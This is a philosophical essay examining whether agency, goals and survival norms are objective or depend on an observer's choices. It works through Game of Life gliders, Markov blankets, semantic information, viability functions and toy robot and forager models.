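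Dennett recommended the intentional stance wherever it is useful. Abel and colleagues suggest that usefulness could become a principle for choosing frames. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, arguing that if attributing a goal is only a way to predict behaviour, several attributions can be equally valid, and no measurement of goal-directedness is objective, since it measures how well a system fits the model someone has applied to it.

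Rajcic and Søgaard's targets include a measure that Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024. By this measure, a mouse in a maze is directed at the cheese to the extent that one can predict its moves by assuming it is trying to reach the cheese. The measure avoids the problem of the zero reward, because a system scores nothing for a goal that its actions cannot affect. But Rajcic and Søgaard imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. They think that whether the mouse is pursuing the black hole depends on how one models the case.

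Their better objection concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that heads for a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, any food, or relief from hunger. Experiments can rule out some of these descriptions. If the mouse ignores bread, it isn't after just any food. But any finite set of experiments leaves some distinctions untested, such as whether the goal is cheese today or cheese in general. The objection applies to survival too, because "keep this battery charged" and "keep some battery charged" fit most of the robot's behaviour equally well.

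Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether a system's goal can be identified from its internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They infer that goals have no unique signature inside a system, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

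The experiment does not support such a broad conclusion. A network's weights determine its answers, so a person could usually find out which task it had learned by running it on examples of both tasks. The weights contained this information, but the second program failed to extract it. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the program's limitations may explain the result.

Ohmura and colleagues object to the intentional stance. They argue that predicting behaviour is different from finding the mechanism that produces it, and that interpretations will vary with the kind of agency an observer expects. Dennett, however, held that beliefs were objective, though people could detect them only by adopting the intentional stance. Observing the robot can show whether "it wants to recharge" predicts its behaviour better than "it wants to visit the corner", and the answer does not depend on the observer.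 If two attributions predict equally well, Dennett's view gives no reason to think that only one of them is true.

### Relative to a frame, but still a fact

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They offer no formal definition of a reference frame and no proof that agency depends on one, though they think the materials for both exist. Their main claim covers any measurement of any system's agency, but their supporting claims are narrower. They say only that nearly all agents have several plausible boundaries, that some cases have two plausible sets of causal variables, and that many systems are adaptive in one frame and not in another.

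The gap matters because a system has to meet all the conditions together. If a rock fails to be the source of its movement under every choice of variables, then it is not an agent whatever the frame, however easy the other tests are to pass. Similarly, a bacterium might pass every test in every plausible frame. Calling only some frames plausible suggests that some are better than others, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the choice is arbitrary.

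One boundary could be privileged even if many others can be drawn. A mapmaker can draw many lines around and across an island, but the shoreline separates land from water in a way that a line through the middle does not, even though the tide makes its exact position unclear. An objectivist has to find a comparable boundary for agents.

Even if the search fails and agency is relative to a frame, it could still be a matter of fact. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train travelling at 30 metres per second has a velocity of 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Nobody chooses these velocities, and a person using one frame can calculate the velocity in the other. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) treats agency in roughly this way. It formally defines agency relative to what counts as outside the system, what counts as an object, two lengths of time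 and a policy for maintaining the system. It compares systems only when these choices match, and denies that the result is an arbitrary effect of the observer.

The comparison with velocity helps the objectivist less than it may seem to. Physicists have rules for converting velocities from one frame to another, and acceleration is the same in all frames that move at constant velocity relative to one another. Abel and colleagues give no such rules for agency and identify nothing that is the same in every frame. Without a limit on the frames, a rock also has a goal relative to some frame, and that is as much a fact as the robot's goal relative to another. There would then be too many goals, with no more reason to attribute one to the robot than any other. Self-maintenance could solve this problem if it picked out one boundary, or at least ruled out most of them.

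### A glider's boundary

John Conway's Game of Life is a good test of that idea because nothing in it is hidden. It is a grid of cells, each on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. All other cells are off at the next step. A glider is a pattern of five "on" cells that changes shape as it moves and reappears after four steps, one cell further along a diagonal.

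A glider keeps none of its cells for long, so it persists only as an organization. In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (2024), Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul worked out that organization in full. They treated each event that changes or maintains a cell's state as a process, and traced which processes make which others possible. The resulting network has 352 processes and 5,912 links. Of these processes, 32 depend on others but support none, because they belong to the waste that a glider leaves behind, and the other 320 form a closed set.

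From this network they derived the conditions under which a glider survives. They considered every on/off arrangement of 78 cells, enough to cover a glider and its immediate surroundings. About 144 million billion of these arrangements have a glider in the middle, and roughly one in 786 of those still has a glider one step later. The fraction is small partly because most arrangements crowd the glider with cells that are on. This limit follows from Conway's rules and the way the glider is organized, and no programmer wrote it into the Game of Life. However, turning it into a measure of survival requires further choices.

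This is the best evidence that self-production can mark off an individual without an observer's help. But someone still had to start with the glider's organization and ask what would preserve it. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, an earlier article by Beer, makes this starting point explicit when it divides disturbances into destructive and harmless ones "by adopting an autopoietic perspective". Someone who asked how long any five cells stay on would derive a different limit that followed just as strictly from the rules. The glider's limit concerns something that keeps producing itself, but that is an advantage only if self-production is the right test of an individual.

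The test also counts some unlikely patterns as individuals. According to *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020), Beer found that two simpler patterns are also autopoietic: the blinker, a row of three cells that flips between horizontal and vertical, and the block, a stationary square of four cells. The paper suggests, without a formal proof, that every pattern that stays still, repeats or travels is autopoietic.

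A block looks like a rock, but the rules let it repair minor damage. If someone switches off one of its four cells, the other three switch it back on at the next step. If someone switches off two, the remaining two also switch off, which destroys the block. A defender of the test can accept that the block is an individual but deny that it is an agent, because it does nothing to regulate its relations with its surroundings.

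The location of a glider's edge is also unclear. *Simulated Autopoiesis in Liquid Automata* (2024) treats the boundary as the surrounding cells that must be in a particular state, on or off, for the glider to survive, and points out that this boundary cannot hold the glider together or protect it. A biological cell's membrane does both. Beer counts the glider as having a boundary because the glider's own processes produce the boundary and depend on it. Although they agree about every cell on the grid, the two descriptions differ over what a boundary has to do.

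Collisions are harder still. Biehl (2018) notes in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* that when two gliders collide and a glider comes out, many methods for picking out patterns cannot determine whether it is one of the original two, because they identify patterns at each moment and then have to match them up. Even knowing the state of every cell throughout the collision does not settle which glider survived. Tracing closure runs into a similar difficulty. Biehl reports that Beer recognises the need for further decisions to cover cases where closure lapses for a moment or one kind of closure turns into another. A robot that breaks down and restarts with some new parts would raise the same question of whether it is still the original.

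### Markov blankets

The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed using a Markov blanket as a statistical boundary. A Markov blanket is a set of variables separating inside from outside, such that once someone knows their state, learning about the outside tells them nothing more about the inside. For a cell, the blanket would roughly be the membrane, including both the parts that respond to the surroundings and the parts that act on them.

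As part of his free energy principle, Friston argued in 2013 that any system that is bounded by a Markov blanket and settles into a steady pattern of states will appear to maintain itself actively. Free energy is an upper limit on how improbable the system's sensory states are, given the states it usually occupies. A system that keeps free energy low therefore tends to stay in its usual states. If this were enough for having a goal, any system with such a boundary and a steady pattern of states would have one.

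But blankets are very common. Suppose 100 small magnets stand in a row, and each flips at random, influenced only by its nearest neighbours. Once the row has reached a steady state, magnets 20 and 30 form a blanket around the nine between them. The same is true of every other stretch with a magnet on either side, which makes 4,851 stretches in all. Nobody would count 4,851 individuals in the row, so a blanket alone is not enough to identify an individual.

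Critics of Friston's argument, including Jelle Bruineberg and his colleagues, also object that a Markov blanket is a feature of a statistical model. A scientist chooses the variables and then finds a blanket among them. Anyone who treats the blanket as the organism's real edge has to assume that those variables were the right ones. Defenders could answer that some variables describe a cell better than others, but then the choice of variables largely determines the boundary that the blanket was supposed to identify.

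Friston also assumes a steady pattern of states. A tadpole does not keep returning to its usual states, because it is turning into a frog. Organisms also move and replace their material, so the blanket has to move with them. Biehl thinks that Friston's version, as it stood, had the same trouble with collisions as other methods that match patterns from one moment to the next. Even where the assumptions hold, Friston concludes only that the system appears to maintain itself. The organizational account requires the system to produce some of its own constraints, and a system can have a blanket without doing so.

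### Causal integration

Integrated information theory, developed to explain consciousness, suggests another way to find a boundary. It measures how much of a system's causal structure would be lost by cutting the system into parts, and draws the boundary where this measure is highest. Larissa Albantakis and others have used it to find the boundaries of simulated agents. Once the units and the measure are fixed, the boundary does not depend on the observer.

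Someone still has to choose the units and the measure. The theory also counts only the system with the highest value among several that overlap, so a tiny difference in integration could decide which of two nearly identical collections of parts is an individual. Biehl notes that researchers designed the measure for networks inside an agent, where it picks out a single main system, and not for finding agents in a wider world.

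Biehl proposes a measure of his own that looks for whole patterns in space and time. A pattern is an entity if each part of it makes the rest more probable. For a pattern of two cells that are both on, the measure is:

log₂ [ p(both on) / ( p(first on) × p(second on) ) ]

If two cells are each on half the time and are on together 40 per cent of the time, the result is log₂(0.4 / 0.25), or about 0.68. Independent cells would be on together 25 per cent of the time, giving a result of zero. For larger patterns, Biehl calculates the result for every way of dividing the pattern into parts and takes the lowest. Because a pattern can extend over time, he needs no separate rule for matching a glider before a collision with one after it.

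In the Game of Life, however, the rules determine each step completely, so the chance that two cells are on together depends on how likely one assumes each starting grid to be. Different assumptions could yield different entities. Biehl also accepts that soap bubbles pass his test, and he leaves goals for later work.

These tests can disagree about a single machine. In the robot whose pump, filter and valve rebuild one another, the closure test counts the processor as part of the environment. A measure of causal integration might instead draw the boundary around the processor and exclude the pump, because the processor's circuits affect one another in many more ways. Each result could be objective by its own test. But if the robot's goals come from what it maintains, a boundary around the processor leaves out the parts that do the maintaining. An objectivist who wants survival to be the source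 of goals therefore has a reason to prefer closure, but that reason will not persuade someone who doubts that goals come from self-maintenance.

### An agent with a chosen heart

A designer can avoid all these difficulties by stipulating what has to survive. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring described an artificial agent that receives reward as long as a chosen pattern, its "heart", exists. Whether the agent has succeeded is then a clear fact that does not depend on what anyone thinks later.

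The designer still chooses the heart. Suppose the heart is a block in the Game of Life, and the agent is a much larger pattern that shields the block from passing gliders. The block's organization determines which disturbances destroy it, but nothing in the larger pattern's organization makes this block its heart. The designer could have chosen another block, or a blinker on the far side of the grid, without changing any of the agent's cells.

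The designer also has to decide whether a copy of the block counts. If any block of the right shape will do, the agent could build a second one somewhere undisturbed and stop protecting the first. If only the original counts, the designer needs a rule for whether a block that has lost a cell and regained it is still the original. The agent might even find that the safest arrangement is to seal the block off and then take itself apart. That would be a complete success under the reward rule, although the pattern that protected the block would no longer exist.

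## How survival is measured and who chooses the measure

Orseau and Ring's agent survives as long as its heart exists, so it has either survived or not. Most systems decline gradually. A bacterium short of sugar is alive but closer to breakdown, and a robot with a worn bearing still runs but will probably stop sooner. Scientists quantify such differences with a viability function, which measures how far a system still exists at a given time. If facts about the system determine this function, the system can do better or worse at surviving regardless of what anyone thinks. But if a scientist has to choose the function, the criterion of survival may be the scientist's, just as the choice of heart was the designer's.

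### Information that a system needs to survive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, proposed a way to separate information that matters to a system from mere correlation. The method is meant to work for any physical system, living or not. Economists often make this distinction with a utility function, which scores outcomes, and count information as valuable if it raises the score. Kolchinsky and Wolpert object that such information has meaning only for the scientist who assigned the goal. They instead call information semantic, or meaningful, if the system needs it to go on existing.

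Their method has five steps:

1. Divide the world into a system and its environment.
2. Choose a length of time, τ, and a probability distribution over the starting states of both.
3. Let both run until τ, and calculate the system's viability.
4. Go back to the start, scramble the correlations between system and environment, and run them again.
5. Subtract the second viability from the first.

The value of the information is how much worse the system does at staying in existence when its correlations with the environment are scrambled. Scrambling keeps the same range of system and environment states but pairs them at random, replacing the joint probability p(x, y) of system state x and environment state y with the product p(x)p(y). The value is positive if the correlations were helping to keep the system in existence and negative if they were making it do worse. For example, a mutant bacterium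 that sensed food and swam away from it would do better with its senses scrambled.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate the method with a rock, a hurricane and a bird. If someone swapped rocks between fields at random, the rocks would crumble no faster over the next year, so their information is worth almost nothing. A hurricane needs a flow of energy from warm water to cold air, but in different surroundings that also had both, it would be in much the same condition an hour later. A bird that has hidden food in a forest remembers where the food is. In a random environment it could not find its food and would be more likely to die within the year, so its information is worth a lot.

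These are thought experiments, not measurements, but they distinguish birds from hurricanes, which the 2009 definition of closure did not. They also consider the hurricane over an hour but the bird over a year, and a bird that had lost its food would be fine after an hour too.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble only part of the information to find out how much of it matters. Suppose a system has one bit of information about which of two places contains food, and 1,000 bits about things that never affect it. Scrambling the 1,000 bits doesn't affect its survival, so it has one bit of semantic information. They also simulated an agent in the middle of a row of five sites, one of which has food. Identifying the site takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat from one site away, so it makes no difference which of the middle three sites has the food, and only 1.37 bits matter.

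### Why use entropy?

As their viability function, Kolchinsky and Wolpert chose negative Shannon entropy:

V = −S = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x at time τ. The entropy S measures how widely the probability is spread. It is 0 if the system is certain to be in one state, and 3 bits if eight states are equally likely. A system therefore has high viability if its state is predictable.

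This is less strange than it sounds, because few arrangements of matter are alive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that the atoms of an *E. coli* bacterium have about 2^46,000,000 times as many possible arrangements as living ones. If the probability is spread over a huge number of states, little of it can fall on the few in which the system maintains itself. With n possible states, of which a are living, they derive an approximate limit:

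p(alive) ≤ (log₂ n − S) / (log₂ n − log₂ a)

For example, if 2^1,000 of the 2^2,000 possible states are living and the entropy is 1,500 bits, the chance of being alive is at most about 500/1,000, or one half.

Physicists can also use entropy to compare the energy needed to get information with the benefit of having it. One bit about which of two places has a hamburger could take as little as 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules to get at room temperature. The hamburger provides a million joules in this example. Without that bit, a system with time to visit only one place would miss the hamburger half the time.

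High entropy makes survival unlikely, but low entropy doesn't make it likely, because a dead system can also be predictable. Kolchinsky and Wolpert recognise this problem. They also note that low entropy doesn't preserve identity, since humans and rhinoceroses both have it. A person who turned into a rhinoceros might therefore lose no viability by this measure.

### A forager with nine places to look

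In this invented example, food is at one of nine sites, and a forager remembers which one. It survives with probability 0.9 if it goes to the right site and dies if it goes anywhere else. With its memory scrambled, it picks the right site one time in nine, so it survives with probability 0.1.

Suppose there is one living state, but death can leave eight equally likely kinds of remains. With the memory intact, the forager has a 0.1 chance of death. The uncertainty about whether it is alive contributes 0.47 bits, and death adds 3 bits of uncertainty about the remains, so the total is 0.47 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.77 bits. With the memory scrambled, the chance of death is 0.9, and the total is 0.47 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.17 bits. The value of the memory is the difference, 2.40 bits.

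Now suppose the scientist treats "dead" as a single state. The forager is in one of two states, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 in one case and 0.1 and 0.9 in the other. Both distributions have an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the memory is worth nothing by this measure.

The result can even change sign. A living forager moves around, so a scientist might count eight equally likely living states, one for each place it could be, and a single dead state in which it lies still.

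| Living states | Dead states | Entropy with memory | Entropy with memory scrambled | Value of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.77 bits | 3.17 bits | 2.40 bits |
| 1 | 1 | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 3.17 bits | 0.77 bits | −2.40 bits |

The forager behaves the same way and has the same chances of survival in every row. Only the scientist's way of counting states differs, yet the memory is useful in the first row, useless in the second and harmful in the third.

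An objectivist can reply that physics determines the right way to count. A dead bacterium's molecules have far more possible arrangements than a living one's, so treating death as a single state leaves out most of the entropy. Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow for this by adding the entropy within each broadly described state. In their five-site model, they assigned 100 bits to being dead and none to any living state, and the agent's information was worth 22.1 bits. Most of that value comes from the 100 bits. The model distinguishes only 180 states of the agent, so without the added entropy the information could not have been worth more than log₂ 180, or about 7.5 bits.

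This reply works well for bacteria, which fall apart when they die, but less well for robots. A robot with a flat battery stands still with all its parts in place, whereas a working robot could be anywhere in the building. At the level of detail an engineer would normally use, the stopped robot could easily have the lower entropy, and so count as more viable.

### What the scientist has to choose

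Kolchinsky and Wolpert name the first six choices in this table, and the nine-site example adds the seventh.

| Choice | For the bird | How another choice could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The bird without its hidden food | If the food counts as part of the bird, scrambling the bird's links to its environment leaves the memory accurate |
| Length of time | One year | After an hour, a bird that has lost its food is still well fed |
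| Starting distribution | Birds that have already hidden food | Before they hide any, there is no memory to scramble |
| Kind of information | What the bird remembers at the start | A bacterium relies on what it senses as it swims |
| Way of scrambling | Putting each bird in a random environment | A milder method could leave the right tree in memory but not the right branch |
| Viability function | Negative entropy | The chance of being alive |
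| Level of detail | Not specified | One dead state or eight |

Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe the boundary, the timescale and the starting distribution as generally "subjective" choices, and write that the viability function is "exogenously determined by the scientist analyzing the system". Yet they say that self-maintenance is an intrinsic goal of organisms and similar systems, rather than one that a scientist assigns.

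These two claims are compatible if the function only measures a goal that exists anyway. Choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit doesn't make temperature subjective, because the warmer of two rooms is always the same on both scales. Viability functions are not consistent in this way. If viability is the chance of being alive, the forager's memory raises it from 0.1 to 0.9 in every row of the nine-site table. Negative entropy gives the same result in only one row.

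An objectivist could therefore measure survival by the chance of being alive instead of by entropy. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this a natural definition, but point out that someone first has to specify which states count as alive (the viability set), and that this is extremely difficult even for *E. coli*. They also consider measuring how far a system is from thermodynamic equilibrium, which would suit the idea that living things must keep working to avoid running down. However, a layer of liquid between a hot plate and cooler air never settles into an equilibrium, so its distance from equilibrium is undefined.

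Kolchinsky and Wolpert also argue that a viability function is less arbitrary than a utility function, because it has to apply to every physical system and because a system almost always has to exist to do well by any other standard. But positive entropy also applies to every physical system, and by that measure a system would succeed by falling apart. Their second reason is a better one for singling out survival, though it makes survival a means to other goals and not a goal in itself.

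### Choosing whatever gives the highest value

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that scientists could avoid some of these choices by searching for the boundary, timescale and starting distribution that give the most semantic information. A program might then find agents in a physical system automatically. In a simulated forest, for example, it might find that a boundary around a bird gives more semantic information than one around half a bird and a branch.

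The first difficulty is choosing what to maximize. Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave open whether it should be the amount of semantic information, its value or its value per bit, and these can give very different results. They ran a version of the five-site model in which the agent moves away from food. This agent had the same 1.37 bits of semantic information as the food-seeker, but its value was −13.7 bits, so a search for the largest amount could not distinguish the two agents.

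A search for the highest value would favour large groups. If two foragers each have their own nine sites, their entropies add up, so their memories are together worth 4.80 bits, more than either forager's alone. The total for a flock of a hundred would be higher still. Value per bit would be the same for one forager as for a hundred, so using that measure instead would not single out the individual either.

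Searching for the best starting distribution could even give a hurricane valuable information. Suppose half the cases are hurricanes over warm sea and half are calm air over land. Re-pairing the air with its surroundings at random would put half the hurricanes over land. If those died out within two days while the hurricanes at sea continued, and the calm air stayed calm, the chance of finding a hurricane would then be 25 per cent instead of 50. The hurricane in the original example had little valuable information partly because every case had warm water.

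So maximizing is a choice, and it requires further choices about what to maximize and what to search over. It also doesn't determine the viability function, because the search uses that function to score the candidates. An objectivist could still defend the method by its results. If one rule picked out cells, animals and nothing absurd across many simulated worlds, that would be some evidence that it had found a real kind of thing. Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave this work for the future.

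### A cell with a calculable limit

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also suggest deriving viability from a system's attractors. An attractor is a state, or set of states, towards which a system tends from many starting points. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013) had already done something similar with a model cell in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*.

In their model, [A] is the concentration of all the chemicals in the cell's metabolism, and [F] is the concentration of food. The metabolic chemicals turn food into more of themselves, but they also break down. With the constants that Barandiaran and Egbert chose, [A] changes at this rate:

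d[A]/dt = −0.075[A]³ + 0.5[F][A]² − [A]

The first term is the reverse reaction, which turns the chemicals back into food. The second is growth and the third is decay.

Suppose [F] stays at 1.4. If [A] is 3, the rate is about −2.0 + 6.3 − 3.0 = 1.3, so the metabolism grows. If [A] is 1, the rate is about −0.1 + 0.7 − 1.0 = −0.4, so it shrinks. [A] settles at 7.57 if it starts above 1.76 and declines to zero if it starts below. If [F] stays below about 1.1, the metabolism shrinks at any [A].

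Nobody wrote the limit of 1.76 into the model. It follows from the reactions, as the glider's limit follows from the rules of the Game of Life. Barandiaran and Egbert use such limits to divide the living states into three regions:

- In the viable region, the cell will survive if its surroundings stay the same.
- In the precarious region, it will die if they stay the same, but more food could save it.
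- In the terminal region, it is still alive but no increase in food can come soon enough, for example because its membrane lets food in too slowly.

For each precarious state, they then calculate the smallest steady increase in food that would return the cell to the viable region in time. They call these values the normative field. A cell with little [A] and little food needs a large increase, while a cell with plenty of [A] has more time and needs a smaller one. The field gives an exact form to the idea Di Paolo wanted to capture, that a cell can be alive but doing badly. They define behaviour as following the norm if it changes the food supply in the direction given by the field.

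Barandiaran and Egbert also let three simulated cells swim in a food gradient, much as *E. coli* does, with some random error in their sensing. One cell moved towards food but started too far away to get there in time, and died. Another started in the precarious region, went the wrong way twice and still recovered. The third also survived. In this model, acting wrongly is therefore not the same as dying.

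Barandiaran later applied the same idea to the parts of a system. A part works properly if its effects go in the direction of the normative field. It is subfunctional if its effects go in that direction but too slowly, like a slow pump in the toy cell. It is malfunctional if its effects do not go in that direction, like a pump that removes fat from the cell's membrane, and nonfunctional if it does nothing, like a jammed pump.

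### What still counts as the cell?

Zero is also an attractor in this model. A starving cell tends towards zero as reliably as a well-fed cell tends towards 7.57, and nothing in the equation makes one a success and the other a failure. Negative entropy would not distinguish them either, because the concentrations are as predictable when every cell has settled at zero as when every cell has settled at 7.57.

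An objectivist can reasonably reply that no cell is left at zero. The metabolism maintains itself at a concentration of 7.57 and has stopped at zero, and this difference does not depend on anyone's preference for life.

But this reply assumes that [A] measures the cell. Barandiaran and Egbert point out that if the cell burst, [A] would measure chemicals loose in the dish, and a high value would no longer mean that anything was alive. Someone has to say when [A] stops describing the cell. Barandiaran and Egbert acknowledge that their definition of the living region needs more justification, and that "essential variable", their term for quantities like [A], needs more explanation. They also allow scientists to set the limits by experiment, for example by counting a heart rate of zero as death.

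Once the scientist decides what counts as death, the line between recovery and decline follows from the model. This leaves the scientist much less freedom than choosing a viability function from scratch. An objectivist could reduce that freedom further by identifying death with the loss of closure, but the choice of boundary and timescale would then matter again.

The cell's behaviour is also partly separate from its norm, because the cell swims in response to [F] alone. A cell with a failing metabolism therefore steers in the same way as a healthy one. This happens to work because more food is always good in the model. Barandiaran and Egbert admit that such a cell follows its norm blindly, and doubt whether it is fully an agent. In *Behaviour and the Origin of Organisms*, Egbert, Hanczyc and colleagues (2023) describe an alternative, viability-based behaviour, in which a simple entity regulates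 its environment in response to its own health. They suggest that the forerunners of life may already have done this. Such a cell would be more closely connected to its norm, because the state that determines whether it survives would also affect what it does.

In *The only wrong cell is the dead one*, Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo argue that a lone cell has no norms, only dispositions, like sugar's disposition to dissolve in water. A smoker is disposed to light a cigarette, and a doctor's advice can give him a norm that stops him, but nobody can correct a bacterium. They draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who adds 2 to 1,000, gets 1,004, and says he was following the rule "add 2 up to 1,000, then 4". If his own way of continuing determined what was right, he could never be wrong. They conclude that norms need a community that can correct its members.

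Part of this does not apply to the model cell. The normative field depends on the cell's metabolism rather than on how it swims, so the cell that went the wrong way twice departed from that field. But the cell cannot tell that it has gone wrong, and Heras-Escribano and colleagues think an agent must be able to tell this in order to follow a norm. Their requirement seems reasonable for rules that an agent is supposed to understand. It is stricter than necessary for a mere standard of success, but an objectivist who settles for such a standard should not describe the cell as obeying a rule.

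### A forager that runs on fuel

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied Kolchinsky and Wolpert's method to a simulated forager. They replaced negative entropy with expected lifetime, which they call an obvious choice. Expected lifetime avoids the problem in the nine-site example, because the average time until death doesn't depend on how many states count as dead.

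The forager moves at a constant speed and burns fuel. It can collect food within 1 unit and sense it within 4 units, and each piece refills a tenth of its tank. Its world is a square 100 units wide with about 1,000 pieces of food, which decay and reappear elsewhere. The forager starts with half a tank and dies when the tank is empty.

When the forager senses food, it turns and heads for it. Sowinski and colleagues added noise η to the sensor, where 0 means a perfect sense of direction and 1 means a random one. Each sighting then provides log₂(1/η) bits of information about the food's direction. They ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 200 noise levels.

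Moderate noise made almost no difference. The forager's lifetime dropped sharply only when the noise passed a critical value:

η_c = (1/π) arcsin(r/R)

Here r is the collecting distance and R is the sensing distance. With r = 1 and R = 4, the critical noise is about 0.08, which corresponds to 3.6 bits per sighting. At that level the forager can be wrong by up to 14.5 degrees either way and still pass close enough to collect any food it senses. With more noise, it sometimes misses. A full tank lasts one unit of time. Foragers with good sensors lived for about 15 units, while a forager with a random sense of direction would live for about 0.83.

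The threshold stays in the same place whether viability is the average lifetime, the median or another percentile. It also stays the same for the six speeds that Sowinski and colleagues tried, and for four ways of searching when no food is in range. An objectivist can fairly say that choosing between these measures of viability resembles choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Sowinski and colleagues go further and call viability "endogenously defined", meaning that it comes from within the system, whereas Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that the scientist sets it. The forager's lifetime does depend on how it interacts with its environment, not on a separate score. But people chose lifetime as the measure and decided what ends it. Unlike the model cell's metabolism, the forager's body does not break down without fuel. The simulation ends when fuel reaches zero because people wrote that rule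 into the program. Sowinski and colleagues mention in passing that a system's existence can be defined in different ways.

The threshold has little to do with survival. The formula contains only the two distances, and it gives the noise level at which the forager begins to miss its targets. If a designer gave the same forager unlimited fuel and scored it by the coins it collected, its score would presumably begin to fall at the same noise level, although it could no longer die.

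## From staying in existence to particular goals

If the objectivist is right on every point so far, a machine that keeps itself going has a norm of staying in existence, and facts about the machine determine what counts as staying in existence. But agents have more specific goals than this. Bacteria look for sugar, birds build nests and robots sweep floors. The objectivist still has to explain how the general norm gives rise to goals like these.

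### A robot with time to spare

Imagine a robot that gains 3 units of charge for each step it spends at a charger and loses 1 unit for each step it spends anywhere else. It stops for good when its charge reaches zero. If it spends a fraction f of its time charging, its average change in charge per step is:

3f − (1 − f) = 4f − 1

This is zero when f is one quarter. A robot with a 4-unit battery can therefore spend three steps away, return with 1 unit, charge for one step and repeat this forever. With a 10-unit battery it can spend nine steps away and three charging.

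This robot must spend a quarter of its time charging to survive. It could spend the rest sweeping floors, counting pigeons, damaging other robots or standing in a corridor, or it could stay on the charger all the time. All of these lives are equally successful by a norm of survival.

The norm of staying in existence does give the robot one particular goal. Given how the robot works, it has to reach the charger to stay in existence, just as a bacterium has to find sugar because of its metabolism. What a body needs follows from the norm and the facts about that body, and an objectivist can fairly claim those needs as goals that nobody chose.

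The harder it is for an agent to survive, the more its survival needs determine what it does. If a robot gains g units of energy in each step it spends charging and loses one unit in every other step, it has to charge for at least 1/(1 + g) of its time. With a weak charger that adds a third of a unit per step, the robot has to charge three quarters of the time, which leaves little for anything else. Similarly, a shrew that has to eat every few hours has less time for other things than a well-fed person does.

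### The viability kernel

The robot also has to reach the charger before its battery runs out, so the right average is not enough. The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed a theory of problems like this, and its central idea is the viability kernel. Let K be the set of states in which the system still exists. The viability kernel is the set of states in K from which some course of action keeps the system in K at every later time.

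Suppose the robot is d steps from the charger with charge c, and each step uses one unit. It can get back with charge left if and only if c is greater than d, so the kernel contains exactly those states. With 5 units at a distance of 4 steps, it arrives with 1 unit left. With 4 units at the same distance, it still has power, but nothing it does can save it, because it would arrive empty. Barandiaran and Egbert make a similar point about organisms, which lose the capacity to sustain themselves before they physically fall apart.

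The viability kernel differs from the regions of their model cell because it includes only the states from which the system can survive through its own actions. A cell that could recover if a scientist added sugar to the dish, but could not swim to sugar in time, is precarious in their sense but outside the kernel.

At the edge of the kernel, for example 4 steps away with 5 units, the robot has to head straight back to survive. With 6 units it can also wait for one step, and with 7 it can move one step further away. Deeper inside the kernel, every action lets it survive for now. According to Barandiaran and Egbert, the fundamental norm in earlier models of adaptive behaviour was "do not cross the boundary". This norm only forbids leaving a region, so it gives no reason to go to one place inside it rather than another.

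### Living as long as possible

An objectivist could reply that the robot should live for as long as possible, not just avoid running out of power. Real machines break down, so no course of action guarantees survival forever, and the kernel of a real robot is strictly speaking empty. It seems natural to ask instead which course gives the longest expected lifetime, the measure Sowinski and colleagues used for their forager.

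This reply can settle how the robot should spend its time when some places are riskier than others. Suppose the robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down during each step at the charger and a 1 in 500 chance during each step elsewhere. If it never leaves the charger, it lasts 1,000 steps on average. If it spends three quarters of its time away, it lasts only about 570, so it should never leave. But if the risk is 1 in 1,000 everywhere, every schedule that keeps the battery from running out gives an expected lifetime of 1,000 steps, and the rule again doesn't determine how the robot should spend its time.

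The rule also needs a time horizon, a limit on how far ahead to count. Suppose the robot has three plans. It can stay with its present charger, which will fail after 1,000 steps. It can move to another building, with a 10 per cent chance of destruction on the way and 3,000 steps of life if it arrives. Or it can attempt a refit that has a 95 per cent chance of destroying it but gives it 100,000 steps of life if it succeeds.

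| Plan | Average steps survived out of the next 500 | Out of the next 2,000 | With no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Move | 450 | 1,800 | 2,700 |
| Refit | 25 | 100 | 5,000 |

Each horizon favours a different plan. The plan favoured in the last column almost certainly destroys the robot at once. It would be odd for a norm of survival to require that, even though the last column leaves nothing out. Without a limit, the rule also fails for the original robot, which never breaks down. Every schedule that keeps it charged gives it an infinite expected lifetime, so they all tie.

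A deeper problem is that self-maintenance gives no reason to maximize survival. The best argument for the norm of survival was that a bacterium still exists because of what it does, so its survival explains why there is anything to assess. That argument requires only that the bacterium has done enough to survive, since one that could have lived longer is just as much a product of its own activity.

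### When goals work against survival

So far survival has left goals open. In some cases it seems to oppose them:

- *E. coli* swims towards alpha-methylaspartate, a compound that resembles the amino acid aspartate closely enough to set off the same sensor. The cell cannot feed on it.
- In a human embryo, cells between the fingers dismantle themselves, which separates the fingers. Some bacteria kill themselves when a virus infects them, before the virus can multiply and reach their neighbours.
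- Pacific salmon stop eating when they swim upriver to breed, and die soon after spawning.
- People knowingly give up their lives for their children, for strangers or for a cause.

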